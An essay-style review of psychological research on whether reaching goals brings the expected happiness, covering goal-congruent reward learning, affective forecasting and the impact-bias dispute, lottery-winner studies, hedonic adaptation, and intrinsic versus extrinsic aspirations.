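Fusion and promotion are different. In the theory, fusion leads people to see the activity as *more* useful for reaching the goal, and to feel about the activity as they feel about the goal. Neither effect means that they would carry on if the activity stopped serving the goal. The first runner might give up as soon as running began to leave them exhausted. Fusion is more like the relation Mill described between music and happiness, where the activity is part of the end. To show promotion, researchers would have to let an activity fuse with its goal, then stop it from serving that goal and see who kept going.

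Fishbach and Woolley argue in *The structure of intrinsic motivation* that people who experience their work as an end in itself are more interested in it and enjoy it more, and that this is key to persistence. Persistence helps while the work serves its purpose, but it could become a problem if the desire to do the work outlived that purpose.

The theory also implies that earning money is unlikely to fuse with its purposes. In the theory, fusion depends on a unique connection and a quick result, but money serves almost any purpose and often does so years later. Mill, by contrast, thought that people come to love money because it leads to so many satisfactions, and Simmel thought that means become ends more easily when the chain to the final purpose is long. So either misers come to love money through some other process, or one of these accounts is wrong about which connections matter.

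### Pictures that became rewards

People seem able to make almost anything rewarding by adopting it as a goal. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2022), people learned by trial and error, with abstract pictures in place of ordinary rewards. Even pictures they had seen only once could guide their learning, according to an earlier version of the paper, and the pictures produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits.

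Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, replicated the learning result. Participants had to find out which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, the researchers showed two abstract pictures before each trial, labelled one of them the goal, and showed that picture again after a correct answer. Guessing would give 33 per cent correct. A 2025 preprint by the same researchers reports these results:

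| Goal picture | People | Correct with points | Correct with goal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on every trial | 90 | 80% | 67% |
| Stayed the same throughout | 93 | 80% | 77% |

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), the published version of that paper, suggests why a stable goal helps. At first, people have to hold the goal in working memory, which leaves less room for learning the task. With consistent experience, they can reduce it to a simple rule, such as "purple is good", and store the rule in long-term memory. In one experiment, people learned better when a single feature, such as colour, separated the goal shapes from the others than when they had to consider colour, shape and filling together, although both versions used the same number of shapes and showed them equally often.

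These experimental results support the idea that people with limited memory store a verdict on a subgoal so they don't have to work it out again. Molinaro and Collins connect this idea with Nguyen's concept of value capture. On their account, simple measures are attractive partly because they take little effort to apply. But their participants were following instructions and had no richer values at stake in the pictures.

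In the experiment where the goal picture never changed, participants also came to like that picture more. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their liking for it only 0.05 higher than for the other picture before the instructions, and 0.65 higher at the end. They still found points slightly more rewarding to receive than the goal picture (3.60 against 3.41).

This result comes closer to promotion than the others. The researchers measured people's attitudes to the picture before it had any role and again after the task was over, when getting it no longer counted as success. People still liked the picture at least a few minutes after it stopped being useful. But they may like a picture without being willing to do anything to see it. Participants had also seen the goal picture more often, because it appeared after every correct answer, and people often come to like what is familiar.

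Another experiment tested whether a picture's earlier role could interfere with its present one. Some pictures were the goal on half of their trials and the picture to avoid on the other half. Participants saw the correct labels at the start of each trial, so the old labels should not have mattered. Yet they chose the right key 55 per cent of the time with these pictures and 62 per cent of the time with pictures whose labels never changed. Something from the earlier trials must have carried over, though it may have been confusion rather than lingering desire. Participants also made more mistakes about which picture was the goal when the labels changed, but those who made more such mistakes did not reliably learn worse.

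Other evidence suggests that goals of this kind usually lose their influence quickly. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, asked people to pick sometimes the best and sometimes the worst of several options. People's choices and most of the related brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the current instruction than on how rewarding it was. What counted as a good option changed when the goal changed, whereas a subgoal that had become an end would have to keep its value after such a change.

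### What would settle the question

A better experiment would begin by letting people earn tokens for several weeks and spend them in a shop that sells things they want. Early on, the researchers would check that people work less for tokens when the shop has little to offer. This would establish that they wanted the tokens as a means to get those things.

The researchers would then close the shop for good and let people earn more tokens by putting up with something unpleasant, such as a harsh noise. Just before each choice, they would remind people that the tokens were now worthless, to rule out inattention. To rule out habit, they would give people plenty of time and have them earn the tokens in an unfamiliar way. Nobody would see how many tokens people collected, so they could not be trying to impress the experimenters.

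A second group would collect the same tokens over the same weeks without ever being able to spend them. This group would show how many people simply enjoy collecting. If people who had once used the tokens as money put up with more noise to get them than this group did, their desire for the tokens would have outlasted their ability to spend them.

The same design could test Mill against the fusion theory. Some participants would get tokens that buy many different things, and others would get tokens that buy only one. If Mill was right about money, people should find the first kind harder to give up, whereas the fusion theory suggests they should find the second kind harder. Even a well-run experiment might find no promotion, but that would not rule it out in misers, who have had decades to become attached to their money.

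## Forecasts of happiness compared with what people felt

Psychologists who study affective forecasting, meaning people's predictions of their own feelings, measure the experience gap by asking people how they expect to feel about an event and then, after it happens, how they feel. The best-known paper in the field offers evidence that failing to get what we want makes us less miserable than we expect. Its evidence is much weaker for the claim made in popular accounts of this research, that getting what we want makes us less happy than we expect.

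### Tenure, relationships and an election

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues compared predicted with reported happiness in three studies, using a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy). In one, they surveyed academics at the University of Texas at Austin about tenure, which makes an academic's job permanent. Assistant professors awaiting a decision predicted how happy they would be over the following ten years if they got tenure and if they did not. Former assistant professors whose tenure had been decided reported how happy they were at the time.

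In another study, single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship, and students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one. Students who had a partner or had been through a break-up reported their current happiness. In the third study, voters in the 1994 Texas governor's election made predictions as they left the polling station, and a researcher telephoned them a month later.

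| Event | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Got tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Began a relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 (six months or less), 5.71 (longer) |
| Candidate won | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Failed to get tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Failed to get tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Went through a break-up | 3.89 | 5.42 (two months or less), 5.46 (longer) |
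| Candidate lost | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The single students were right about how happy people in relationships were. The assistant professors overestimated how happy they would be in the first five years after getting tenure, but their forecasts for the next five were about right. When Gilbert and colleagues combined the three studies, they found almost no bias in forecasts about good events (effect size r = .02 to .12, where 0 means no bias) but substantial bias in forecasts about bad events (r = .38 to .41).

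The groups were small. Only 33 assistant professors made forecasts, the figure of 5.24 comes from 25 people with tenure, and only seven people had failed to get it in the previous five years. In the first two studies, one group made the predictions and a different group reported their feelings. Assistant professors who dreaded failure most may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed were the ones who minded least. Happy people may also find partners more easily, in which case a single student who begins a relationship may not end up as happy as the students who already had one.

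The election study avoided this problem by questioning the same voters twice. The winners were half a point less happy than they had predicted, but there were at most 15 of them, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Someone deciding how hard to work for tenure needs to know how much happier they would be with it than without it. For the first five years, the assistant professors predicted a difference of 2.48 points (5.90 with tenure, 3.42 without). The actual difference between people who had got tenure and those who had not was 0.53 points (5.24 and 4.71). About two-thirds of the error came from the forecasts for being denied tenure, which were too low. If these figures are roughly right, people may overvalue success more because they expect too much misery without it than because they expect too much joy from it.

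### Why forecasts go wrong

Gilbert and colleagues listed six possible causes, two of which have had the most attention since. One is focalism, in which people imagining a future event think only about it and forget what else will be happening then. For example, an assistant professor imagining life with tenure thinks about the tenure but not the leaking roof or the teenage son.

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they expected to think about the game more than they did. When they worked out in detail how they would spend the days after the game before making their predictions, the error shrank but did not disappear.

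The other cause is that people don't foresee how they will cope with a setback, which Gilbert and colleagues call immune neglect. They find excuses for the setback or decide that they never much wanted the thing anyway. In the election study, voters who had opposed George Bush rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to give him the same rating if he won. A month after his victory they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. In a later experiment, students imagined being told that they had the worst of three personality types. They expected to feel equally bad whether the verdict came from a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians, although the program's verdict is easier to dismiss.

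Unnoticed coping could explain why the bias was so much larger for bad events, because people rarely work at making a good feeling stronger. Gilbert and colleagues also suggest, more simply, that the bad events may have seemed further from neutral than the good ones. In that case people had more room to exaggerate them.

Two of the other causes apply to ambitions in particular. People may imagine the wrong event, like someone who looks forward to years of research as a professor but spends them on committees. They may also exaggerate on purpose, since a rosy forecast is pleasant in itself and a grim one can frighten a student into revising. Such forecasts are partly meant to motivate effort, much like the beliefs Soares once recommended, so we should not expect them to be accurate.

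Some later studies found as much bias for good events as for bad ones. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* reports an experiment in which participants made offers that another person could accept or reject. Those whose offers succeeded had expected their happiness to be 6.94 and later rated it 6.34. Those whose offers failed had expected their unhappiness to be 6.01 and later rated it 5.52. *Time heals all wounds?* cites work by Mellers and McGraw in which people overestimated how strongly they would feel about grades, pregnancy tests and the results of diets. So the near-zero average bias for good events may not hold for every kind of success, though having an offer accepted in a laboratory is very different from getting tenure.

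### A dispute about the question

In most of these studies, people imagine an event and then predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. When the time comes, they rate their general happiness, with no mention of the event. Levine and colleagues argued that people misunderstand the first question. Having just imagined winning an election, for example, they think they should predict how they will feel about winning. The researchers then compare this prediction with a rating of general happiness.

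They tested this on 394 students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. Just after it, some rated how happy they were in general, and the rest how happy they were about Obama's victory.

On the general question, both groups had overestimated how much the election would affect their happiness. Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted by 0.48 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. McCain's supporters were happier than they had predicted by 1.44 standard deviations, so the error was again much larger for the losing side. On the specific question, Obama's supporters were slightly happier about his victory than they had predicted, and McCain's supporters felt almost exactly as they had predicted.

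In a second experiment, at least three-quarters of the students who had answered the general question said they had understood it to be about the election. Levine and colleagues then asked students, two weeks before an exam, to predict how happy they would be after getting their grade. To clarify the general question, they had some of the students first predict how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grade disappointed them, this cut the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale.

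The clearer question helped less with good news. Students who did better than they had expected overestimated their happiness by 1.72 points when asked the usual question and by 1.34 when asked the clearer one. Levine and colleagues count the second group as accurate because its error was not statistically significant, but a real error could easily fail to reach significance in a group of only nine students.

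They also reviewed 84 earlier studies and grouped them by what people rated after the event and when they rated it. The figures are again in standard deviations, and a positive figure means people predicted stronger feelings than they later reported.

| What people rated | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| General happiness, after a delay | 0.80 |
| General happiness, straight away | 0.16 |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
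| Feelings about the event, straight away | −0.01 |

Only the first figure reliably differed from zero. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that the review had left out many studies that contradicted it, misclassified others and miscoded some of the rest. They also objected that it averaged experimental conditions meant to have opposite effects. After their corrections, the third figure rose from 0.37 to 0.53 and the fourth from −0.01 to 0.50.

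Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively instead of applying the same rules to all of them. They added that the error was still largest for general questions asked after a delay, even when they excluded or recoded most of the studies their critics objected to. Each of the two disputed averages comes from only about seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change it a lot.

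One disagreement was about what counts as "straight away". Wilson and Gilbert thought that people who had read about a child's death two minutes earlier would obviously still be thinking about it. Levine and colleagues tested this with a newspaper article. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, and gave 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who rated their feelings immediately after reading the full article gave 4.33. Those who first answered two questions about how well it was written and whether it held their attention gave 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute film gave 2.93.

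The experiment supports Levine and colleagues on timing, because most of the error appeared only after the distraction. It is weaker evidence that people forecast their immediate feelings correctly. The immediate readers still felt 0.59 points less bad than the others had predicted. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction Wilson and Gilbert would expect.

Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) later partly settled the matter in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* by asking separately about different aspects of feeling. They questioned 643 students two weeks before an exam and again two days after the students saw their grades. About half got a lower grade than they had expected, and the averages combine good and bad news. On nine-point scales, the students overestimated how strongly they would feel about the grade by only 0.36 points. They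 overestimated its effect on their overall mood by 0.55 points and how often they would feel happy or unhappy about it by 1.16. The general question used in earlier studies produced an error of 2.02.

The bias therefore seems to be real, but smaller than the usual wording made it appear. People are fairly good at predicting how strongly they will feel about a success when they think about it, and worse at predicting how often they will think about it. A professor may feel as proud of her tenure as she expected to, but only on the few days a month when she thinks about it.

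Levine and colleagues argue that the strength of a feeling is often what people should care about, such as when they choose a concert or a holiday. This is reasonable for a concert, which holds people's attention while it lasts, but it seems less convincing for a career, since people usually hope a better job will improve their ordinary days as well.

### Newlyweds and widows

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by asking for forecasts without mentioning the event. Researchers interview the same people every year for the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey. Between 1991 and 2004, participants rated how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compares the forecasts people made in their first interview after a major event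 with their satisfaction five years later. The table gives both as changes from their satisfaction more than three years before the event.

| Event | Predicted change | Change five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.20 | +0.07 | 0.13 too optimistic |
| Death of a spouse | −0.62 | +0.02 | 0.63 too pessimistic |
| Unemployment | −0.38 | −0.16 | 0.21 too pessimistic |
| Disability | −0.49 | −0.29 | 0.20 too pessimistic |

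The error after marriage was the smallest of the four and only weakly significant. It fell to about a third of that size when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people for whom they had both the forecast and the result. Forecasts after the death of a spouse were far more mistaken in every version of the analysis.

Widowed people seem to have failed to foresee how far they would adapt. They may also have misjudged their circumstances, for example by underestimating their chances of finding a new partner, but Odermatt and Stutzer found errors of a similar size among those who stayed widowed. People who separated or divorced made no reliable error in either direction.

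This study is much larger than the one on tenure, and its results point in the same direction. Its main weakness for our purposes is that the newlyweds made their forecasts after the wedding. Their expectations may have been more optimistic when they decided to marry, and those earlier expectations are the ones that would have influenced their choice.

### Choosing between forecasts

Even if people predict correctly, on average, how happy success will make them, many may still be disappointed. If half of all new professors feel a point happier than they predicted and half feel a point less happy, the average error is zero. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, distinguish the average error from the correlation between predicted and actual feelings, which researchers have studied less. Levine and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies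 in which this correlation averaged 0.28. It may be low partly because the general question is ambiguous. In their own election study, the correlation was 0.30 with the general question and 0.89 with the specific one.

Errors in individual forecasts matter more when people choose between goals. Suppose three careers would each bring a person a happiness of 5, but she forecasts 4 for the first, 5 for the second and 6 for the third. Her forecasts are right on average, but she will choose the third career and be one point less happy than she expected. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Because of it, people who get what they chose can often be disappointed even if forecasts are not too high on average. Researchers who ask everyone about the same event, such as tenure, will miss this effect.

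Comparing options can also distort the forecasts themselves. Christopher Hsee, who ran the ice-cream and chocolate experiments, and Jiao Zhang described this problem in *Distinction Bias* (2004). People usually choose between options by comparing them side by side, which makes small differences look important, but afterwards they live with only one. Someone with two job offers can see that one pays $5,000 more, but after taking either job, they rarely compare their salary with the other.

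In one experiment, people imagined that they had published a book of their poems and sold 0, 80, 160 or 240 copies. Those who saw all four numbers expected each increase to make them happier. Those who each saw only one number were less happy with no sales than with 80, but about equally happy with 80, 160 and 240. Comparing the numbers led people to exaggerate the differences between 80, 160 and 240, but not the difference between no sales and some.

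In another experiment, people could recall a failure in their lives while eating a large piece of chocolate, or recall a success while eating a small one. Most people given the choice chose to recall a failure and eat the large piece. Among people given only one of the tasks, those who recalled a success were happier.

Distinction bias is a different error from expecting too much of success. People can exaggerate the difference between two outcomes while being right about their average, which is why Levine and colleagues' review records an average overestimate of exactly zero for one of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. The evidence for distinction bias is also weaker than it once looked, because Anvari and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated two of the experiments in 2021.

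If the bias is real, it should affect ambitions that rest on comparing amounts. A person who wants a bigger house because it has one more bedroom than the present one may hardly notice the extra room a year later. The bias should matter less for someone who wants to escape a noisy street, because noise and quiet feel different even without a comparison.

### Choosing something other than happiness

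These studies all measure happiness or satisfaction, but a low rating after a success suggests a bad decision only if the person was seeking happiness. Nozick meant his experience machine to show that people want other things too, but it did not show how often they would give up happiness to get them. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues described more ordinary choices and asked people which option would make them happier and which they would choose. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for only six.

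The two answers matched about 83 per cent of the time. In the other cases, people chose an option they expected to make them less happy. The mismatches followed a pattern, so they were not just careless answers. People's choices also depended on which option they thought would bring a stronger sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status.

The choices were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to give up sleep when the job is real. The high rate of agreement fits Wilson and Gilbert's view that people who ask about their future mostly want to know how happy they will be. But it doesn't prove that people chose an option because it would make them happier, since such an option is often better in other ways too.

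Someone who takes the $140,000 job expecting to be tired and less happy, and turns out to be right, has no experience gap. A researcher who saw only that such people were less happy might still conclude that they had made a mistake. The assistant professors, by contrast, predicted their own happiness and apparently got the first five years wrong, but this doesn't necessarily mean they chose badly. An academic who wanted tenure for the freedom to work on difficult problems might have tried just as hard for it after seeing the true figure of 5.24. To find out whether the wrong forecast changed her choice, researchers would have to give her the accurate one before she committed herself and see what she chose.

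## Lives followed after the goal was reached

Most forecasting studies check on people once, a few days or months after an event. To find out whether the benefit of a success lasts, researchers have to follow people for years. They also need to estimate how those people would have felt without the success, which is difficult because people who get rich, marry or win promotion differ in many ways from people who don't.

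### Lottery winners

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people adapt to good fortune. As their circumstances improve, they raise their aspirations, so their happiness falls back towards its earlier level. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill.

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea in 1978 by comparing 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people who lived in the same areas. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the others at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also got slightly less pleasure from everyday things such as eating breakfast. A third group, of 29 people paralysed in accidents, rated theirs at 2.96, more than a point below the winners, although popular accounts often say that the two groups ended up equally happy.

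The study was too small to show that winning makes no difference. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, converted its results to the same scale as those of later studies. By their figures, the true effect of the Illinois winners' average prize, $1.18 million in 2011 prices, could have been anything from a drop in happiness of about 0.4 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.7. The original researchers also found their comparison group through the phone book, and people who buy lottery tickets may differ from people who don't.

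Lindqvist and colleagues had a far larger sample and a better comparison. If rich people are happier than poor people, this may be because cheerful, healthy people find it easier to earn money. A lottery rules out that explanation because the winners are drawn at random.

Some of the players had subscribed to a lottery that raises money for the Swedish Social Democratic Party. The researchers matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets that month but had not won a large prize. Other players had used a scratch card to win a place on a television show, where a second draw decided how much money they got. Among these players, the researchers compared people who had drawn different amounts under the same rules in the same year.

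Sweden's statistics office posted questionnaires to these players in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after their draws. The letter did not mention lotteries, so it did not prompt anyone to think about a prize. The researchers received answers from 3,362 players, or 69 per cent, and found no sign that the size of the prize affected whether people replied. They had published their plan for the main analysis before seeing any answers, which left them little room to pick flattering results.

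| Outcome | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | In points on the original scale | Reliably above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.09 (scale of 1 to 6) | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.037 | 0.07 (scale of 0 to 10) | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.03 (scale of 0 to 10) | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.07 (scale of 12 to 48) | No |

These effects are small. A prize of $400,000, spread over 20 years, would pay about $24,000 a year, half the disposable income of a typical household in the sample. By the study's estimates, it would raise life satisfaction by about 0.3 points out of 10 and happiness by about 0.1.

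But the gain in life satisfaction lasted. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, slightly more than in the whole sample. Only the gain in satisfaction with finances seemed to weaken with time. The year of a win is not random, so early and late winners may have differed in other ways, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people adapt completely to having more money.

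Earlier lottery studies had reported much larger benefits, mostly from small prizes. In one British study of 137 winners, the average prize was under $9,000. Scaled up, its result implied that $100,000 would improve mental health by almost three standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above nearly everyone else in the country. In a sample that small, only a very large estimated effect can reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to be exaggerated. For a somewhat larger Swedish study from 2005, Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that a significant result would overstate the true effect nearly sevenfold on average.

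### More satisfied but hardly happier

The life-satisfaction question asks people to judge their lives as a whole. The mental health score is based on how often people reported having various feelings in the past two weeks. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* explains that the score covers problems such as anxiety, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. The happiness question falls somewhere between the two.

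Money may affect how people judge their lives more than how they feel day to day because they take stock of their finances when asked to judge their lives, but not in ordinary moments such as sitting in traffic. This would fit the forecasting evidence that people think about a success less often than they expect to. The Swedish data provide some support. When Lindqvist and colleagues adjusted for satisfaction with finances, the effect of a prize on life satisfaction shrank by 73 per cent.

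The contrast between the effects on happiness and life satisfaction is less clear than it looks. People's answers to the two questions were very similar (a correlation of 0.86), and both questions asked them to consider everything together. Lindqvist and colleagues were surprised that the effects differed so much. The difference narrowed when they left out the largest prizes. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect on happiness was 0.038 and just missed statistical significance. A large prize may well make people slightly happier, by an amount too small to detect in a sample of 3,362.

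Winners who wanted financial security probably got it, but those who expected to wake up cheerful every morning probably didn't. The survey can't show how many were disappointed, because nobody had asked the players beforehand how they expected to feel. The winners also hadn't spent years working towards the prize, so the study shows what money does for people but not what it is like to achieve something.

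### Marriage, pay and promotion

Researchers can't randomly assign marriages or promotions, so they use panel studies, which question the same people every year, and compare each person's ratings after an event with their earlier ones. This accounts for lasting differences between people, such as a cheerful temperament, but not for other things that changed around the same time. The result also depends on which earlier year is used as the baseline, since people often become happier as their wedding approaches.

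In 2003 Richard Lucas and colleagues published an analysis of a German panel that had followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years. On average, people became more satisfied around the time they married and then drifted back towards their earlier level. The newlyweds in the German forecasting study showed a similar pattern.

Lucas and colleagues also found large differences behind these averages. People who reacted strongly to marrying were still far from their earlier level of satisfaction years later, and many others became less satisfied. An average change close to zero may therefore combine marriages that made people lastingly happier with others that made them lastingly less happy. Replication Index (2026) objects that the treadmill theory cannot explain couples who live together happily for 50 years. This is a fair criticism of the idea that everyone adapts to everything. But unhappy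 couples are more likely to part before their fiftieth anniversary, so the couples who reach it are a poor guide to what someone can expect on their wedding day.

Happiness seems to follow a similar course after a rise in income. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2010) studied 7,812 people in Germany and found that about two-thirds of the first year's gain in happiness from a higher income disappeared over the next four years. They found no reliable sign that the gain from a rise in occupational status faded.

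This may be consistent with the lottery study, where the gain did not fade, because Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed nobody in the first five years after a win. If winners had at first been three times as pleased and then partly adapted, the survey would have recorded only the remaining gain. Both studies would then fit a pattern in which people partly adapt to money in the first few years.

An Australian panel study by David Johnston and Wang-Sheng Lee (2013) found that promotions had almost no effect on happiness with life overall. The German results suggest that the benefits should last, since promotions bring status as well as pay. Promoted workers were more satisfied with their jobs at first, and they had more control over their work for longer, but they also had more stress and longer hours. Their mental health was worse two years after the promotion. Adaptation can't fully explain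 this, because getting used to a promotion would return people to their old level, not leave them below it. The burdens of the new job seem to have lasted longer than the pleasure of getting it.

People adapt less fully to some misfortunes. Lindqvist and colleagues compared the long-run effect of a $100,000 prize with the effects of life events in a British panel study by Andrew Clark and Yannis Georgellis. In the year around marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse or the birth of a child, well-being changed by much more than the prize's long-run effect. After 5 to 17 years, most of these changes had shrunk to about the size of the prize's effect, though the estimates are imprecise. Unemployment was the exception, and people in the German forecasting study did not fully adapt to disability either.

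The effects of small daily nuisances can also last. Lindqvist and colleagues used another German study to estimate that $100,000 has about the same long-run benefit as cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute. The comparison is rough because commutes were not assigned at random, but it suggests that someone who takes a better-paid job further from home could end up no more satisfied.

### Graduates and their aspirations

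Some psychologists think the benefit of reaching a goal depends on the kind of goal. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people need to feel free in what they do, capable of doing it and close to others. It predicts that people will benefit from achieving intrinsic aspirations, such as personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and good health, because these meet those needs directly. Achieving extrinsic aspirations, such as wealth, fame and good looks, should benefit them much less.

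"Intrinsic" here describes the content of a goal, not whether it is a final desire. Someone might want good health only to keep earning, or want fame for its own sake.

Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009), in *The path taken*, tested the prediction on American graduates. Shortly before leaving college, 246 students agreed to take part. One year after graduation 164 of them filled in a questionnaire, and a year later 147 filled in another. They rated from 1 to 7 how important each aspiration was and how far they had attained it, and answered questions about their well-being.

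Graduates who initially cared more about an aspiration, whether intrinsic or extrinsic, reported more success with it a year later. Those who had attained more of their intrinsic aspirations had much higher well-being (a standardised coefficient of 0.77, where 1 is normally the maximum). They also had less ill-being, which covered anxiety, negative moods and physical symptoms (−0.66). Attaining extrinsic aspirations was unrelated to well-being (0.00) and was associated with more ill-being (0.38).

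The University of Rochester (2009) announced that progress towards money, looks and admiration "can actually make a person less happy". The simple correlations don't support this:

| Attained | Life satisfaction | Positive mood | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fame | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Good looks | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| Close relationships | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.27 |
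| Personal growth | 0.51 | 0.59 | −0.31 |

Graduates who felt more admired or more attractive were, if anything, happier than the rest. The link with ill-being appeared only after Niemiec and colleagues adjusted for intrinsic attainment, in effect comparing graduates who had equally good relationships, health and personal growth but different amounts of money and admiration. That comparison is legitimate, but when people become admired, other parts of their lives usually change too.

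A more basic problem is that hardly any of these graduates had become rich or famous. Two years out of college, their average rating was 2.30 out of 7 for attainment of wealth and 2.19 for fame. Over the year of the study, average attainment of most aspirations barely changed, and attainment of fame fell slightly. The study therefore compares people who have made a little progress towards wealth with people who have hardly started, and provides very little evidence about what happens to people who become rich.

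The graduates also rated their own success. Someone who is depressed may describe the same friendships as shallower than when they were well, which would produce a strong link between relationships and well-being even if friendships had no effect. Niemiec and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at changes over the year. Graduates whose intrinsic attainment rose also gained in well-being (0.63), while changes in extrinsic attainment were almost unrelated to well-being (−0.02). But intrinsic attainment and well-being rose over the same 12 months, so either could have caused the other.

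If the lack of benefit from money is real, it is to be expected when people have achieved a means but not yet the end. Niemiec and colleagues themselves say that people typically pursue extrinsic goals for the sake of something else. A graduate who wants money for a house and a family may feel little better after saving half a deposit.

### What valuing money goes with

There is much more evidence on what people aspire to than on what they attain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) combined 105 studies of 70,110 people. People who valued intrinsic aspirations more tended to have higher well-being (a correlation of 0.24). How much they valued extrinsic aspirations was almost unrelated to their well-being (0.02). But people who valued extrinsic aspirations more than their other ones tended to have lower well-being (−0.22) and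 higher ill-being (0.23), an effect Bradshaw and colleagues call "universally detrimental".

The last result depends on how researchers calculate the score. They often take a person's average rating for extrinsic aspirations and subtract the average for all seven aspirations. In Bradshaw and colleagues' example, a respondent averages 6 for extrinsic aspirations and 4.57 overall, for a score of 1.43. If that person stopped caring about friends and community, the score would go up even if they wanted money no more than before.

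So the negative correlation could come mostly from what these people don't value. If extrinsic and intrinsic ratings vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, subtracting the intrinsic rating from the extrinsic one would turn their separate correlations of 0.02 and 0.24 into −0.22, the figure Bradshaw and colleagues found. (If the two ratings were unrelated, the result would be −0.16.) The same reasoning doesn't fully explain the link with ill-being, because intrinsic aspirations had a correlation of only −0.11 with it. Wanting wealth or fame may therefore itself be associated with some distress.

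Helga Dittmar and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The relationship between materialism and personal well-being* (2014), a meta-analysis of 259 samples. Scores on the most widely used questionnaires about materialist values had a correlation of −0.19 with well-being. However, some of those questionnaires ask people whether they would be happier if they could afford more things, and an unhappy person is more likely to say yes. The correlation also leaves more than 95 per cent of the differences in well-being unexplained.

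Unhappiness might also be part of why people want money. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that someone who is struggling may look at people who seem happy, notice that many are rich or famous, and decide to become rich too. They add that such a person may never feel successful, because people who become richer start comparing themselves with others who are richer still.

### Goals that fit the person

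One student may study law because the subject fascinates her, and another because his parents would be ashamed if he dropped out. Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot called a goal self-concordant when it fits a person's own developing interests and values. In *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being* (1999), they proposed that people put more sustained effort into such goals, attain them more often, and gain more well-being from attaining them.

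In one of Sheldon and Elliot's studies, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, 169 students listed ten things they typically tried to do in daily life. They rated how far they pursued each one because somebody else wanted them to or the situation demanded it, because they would otherwise feel guilty or ashamed, because they thought it important, and because they enjoyed it. Sheldon and Elliot added the last two ratings and subtracted the first two, then followed the students for three months. The students who attained goals with high scores gained the most.

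Sheldon and Elliot attribute much of that gain to daily experiences of freedom, competence and closeness that people have while working towards the goal. If they are right, the gain comes partly from spending three months on something worthwhile, not only from succeeding. That would help to explain why people can feel so little when they reach a goal that others chose for them, since they had few such experiences along the way.

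This score has the same weakness as the score for extrinsic aspirations. Because it subtracts one kind of reason from another, it can't show whether students benefit from enjoying a goal or from not feeling pressured. Sezer (2024), a review of more than 25 years of this research, therefore treats the two kinds of reason separately. An earlier meta-analysis by Richard Koestner and colleagues (2008) found that people made more progress when they enjoyed or valued their goals, but feeling pressured made no clear difference to progress.

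A self-concordant goal need not be a final desire. A student's goal of passing a dull statistics course can be self-concordant even if she thinks the course important only for her career. A subgoal that has become an end can also be self-concordant. A miser who saves wholeheartedly and enjoys it would score high on self-concordance, so by this theory he should benefit from every deposit, while a miser who wishes he could stop should be disappointed.

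### The arrival fallacy

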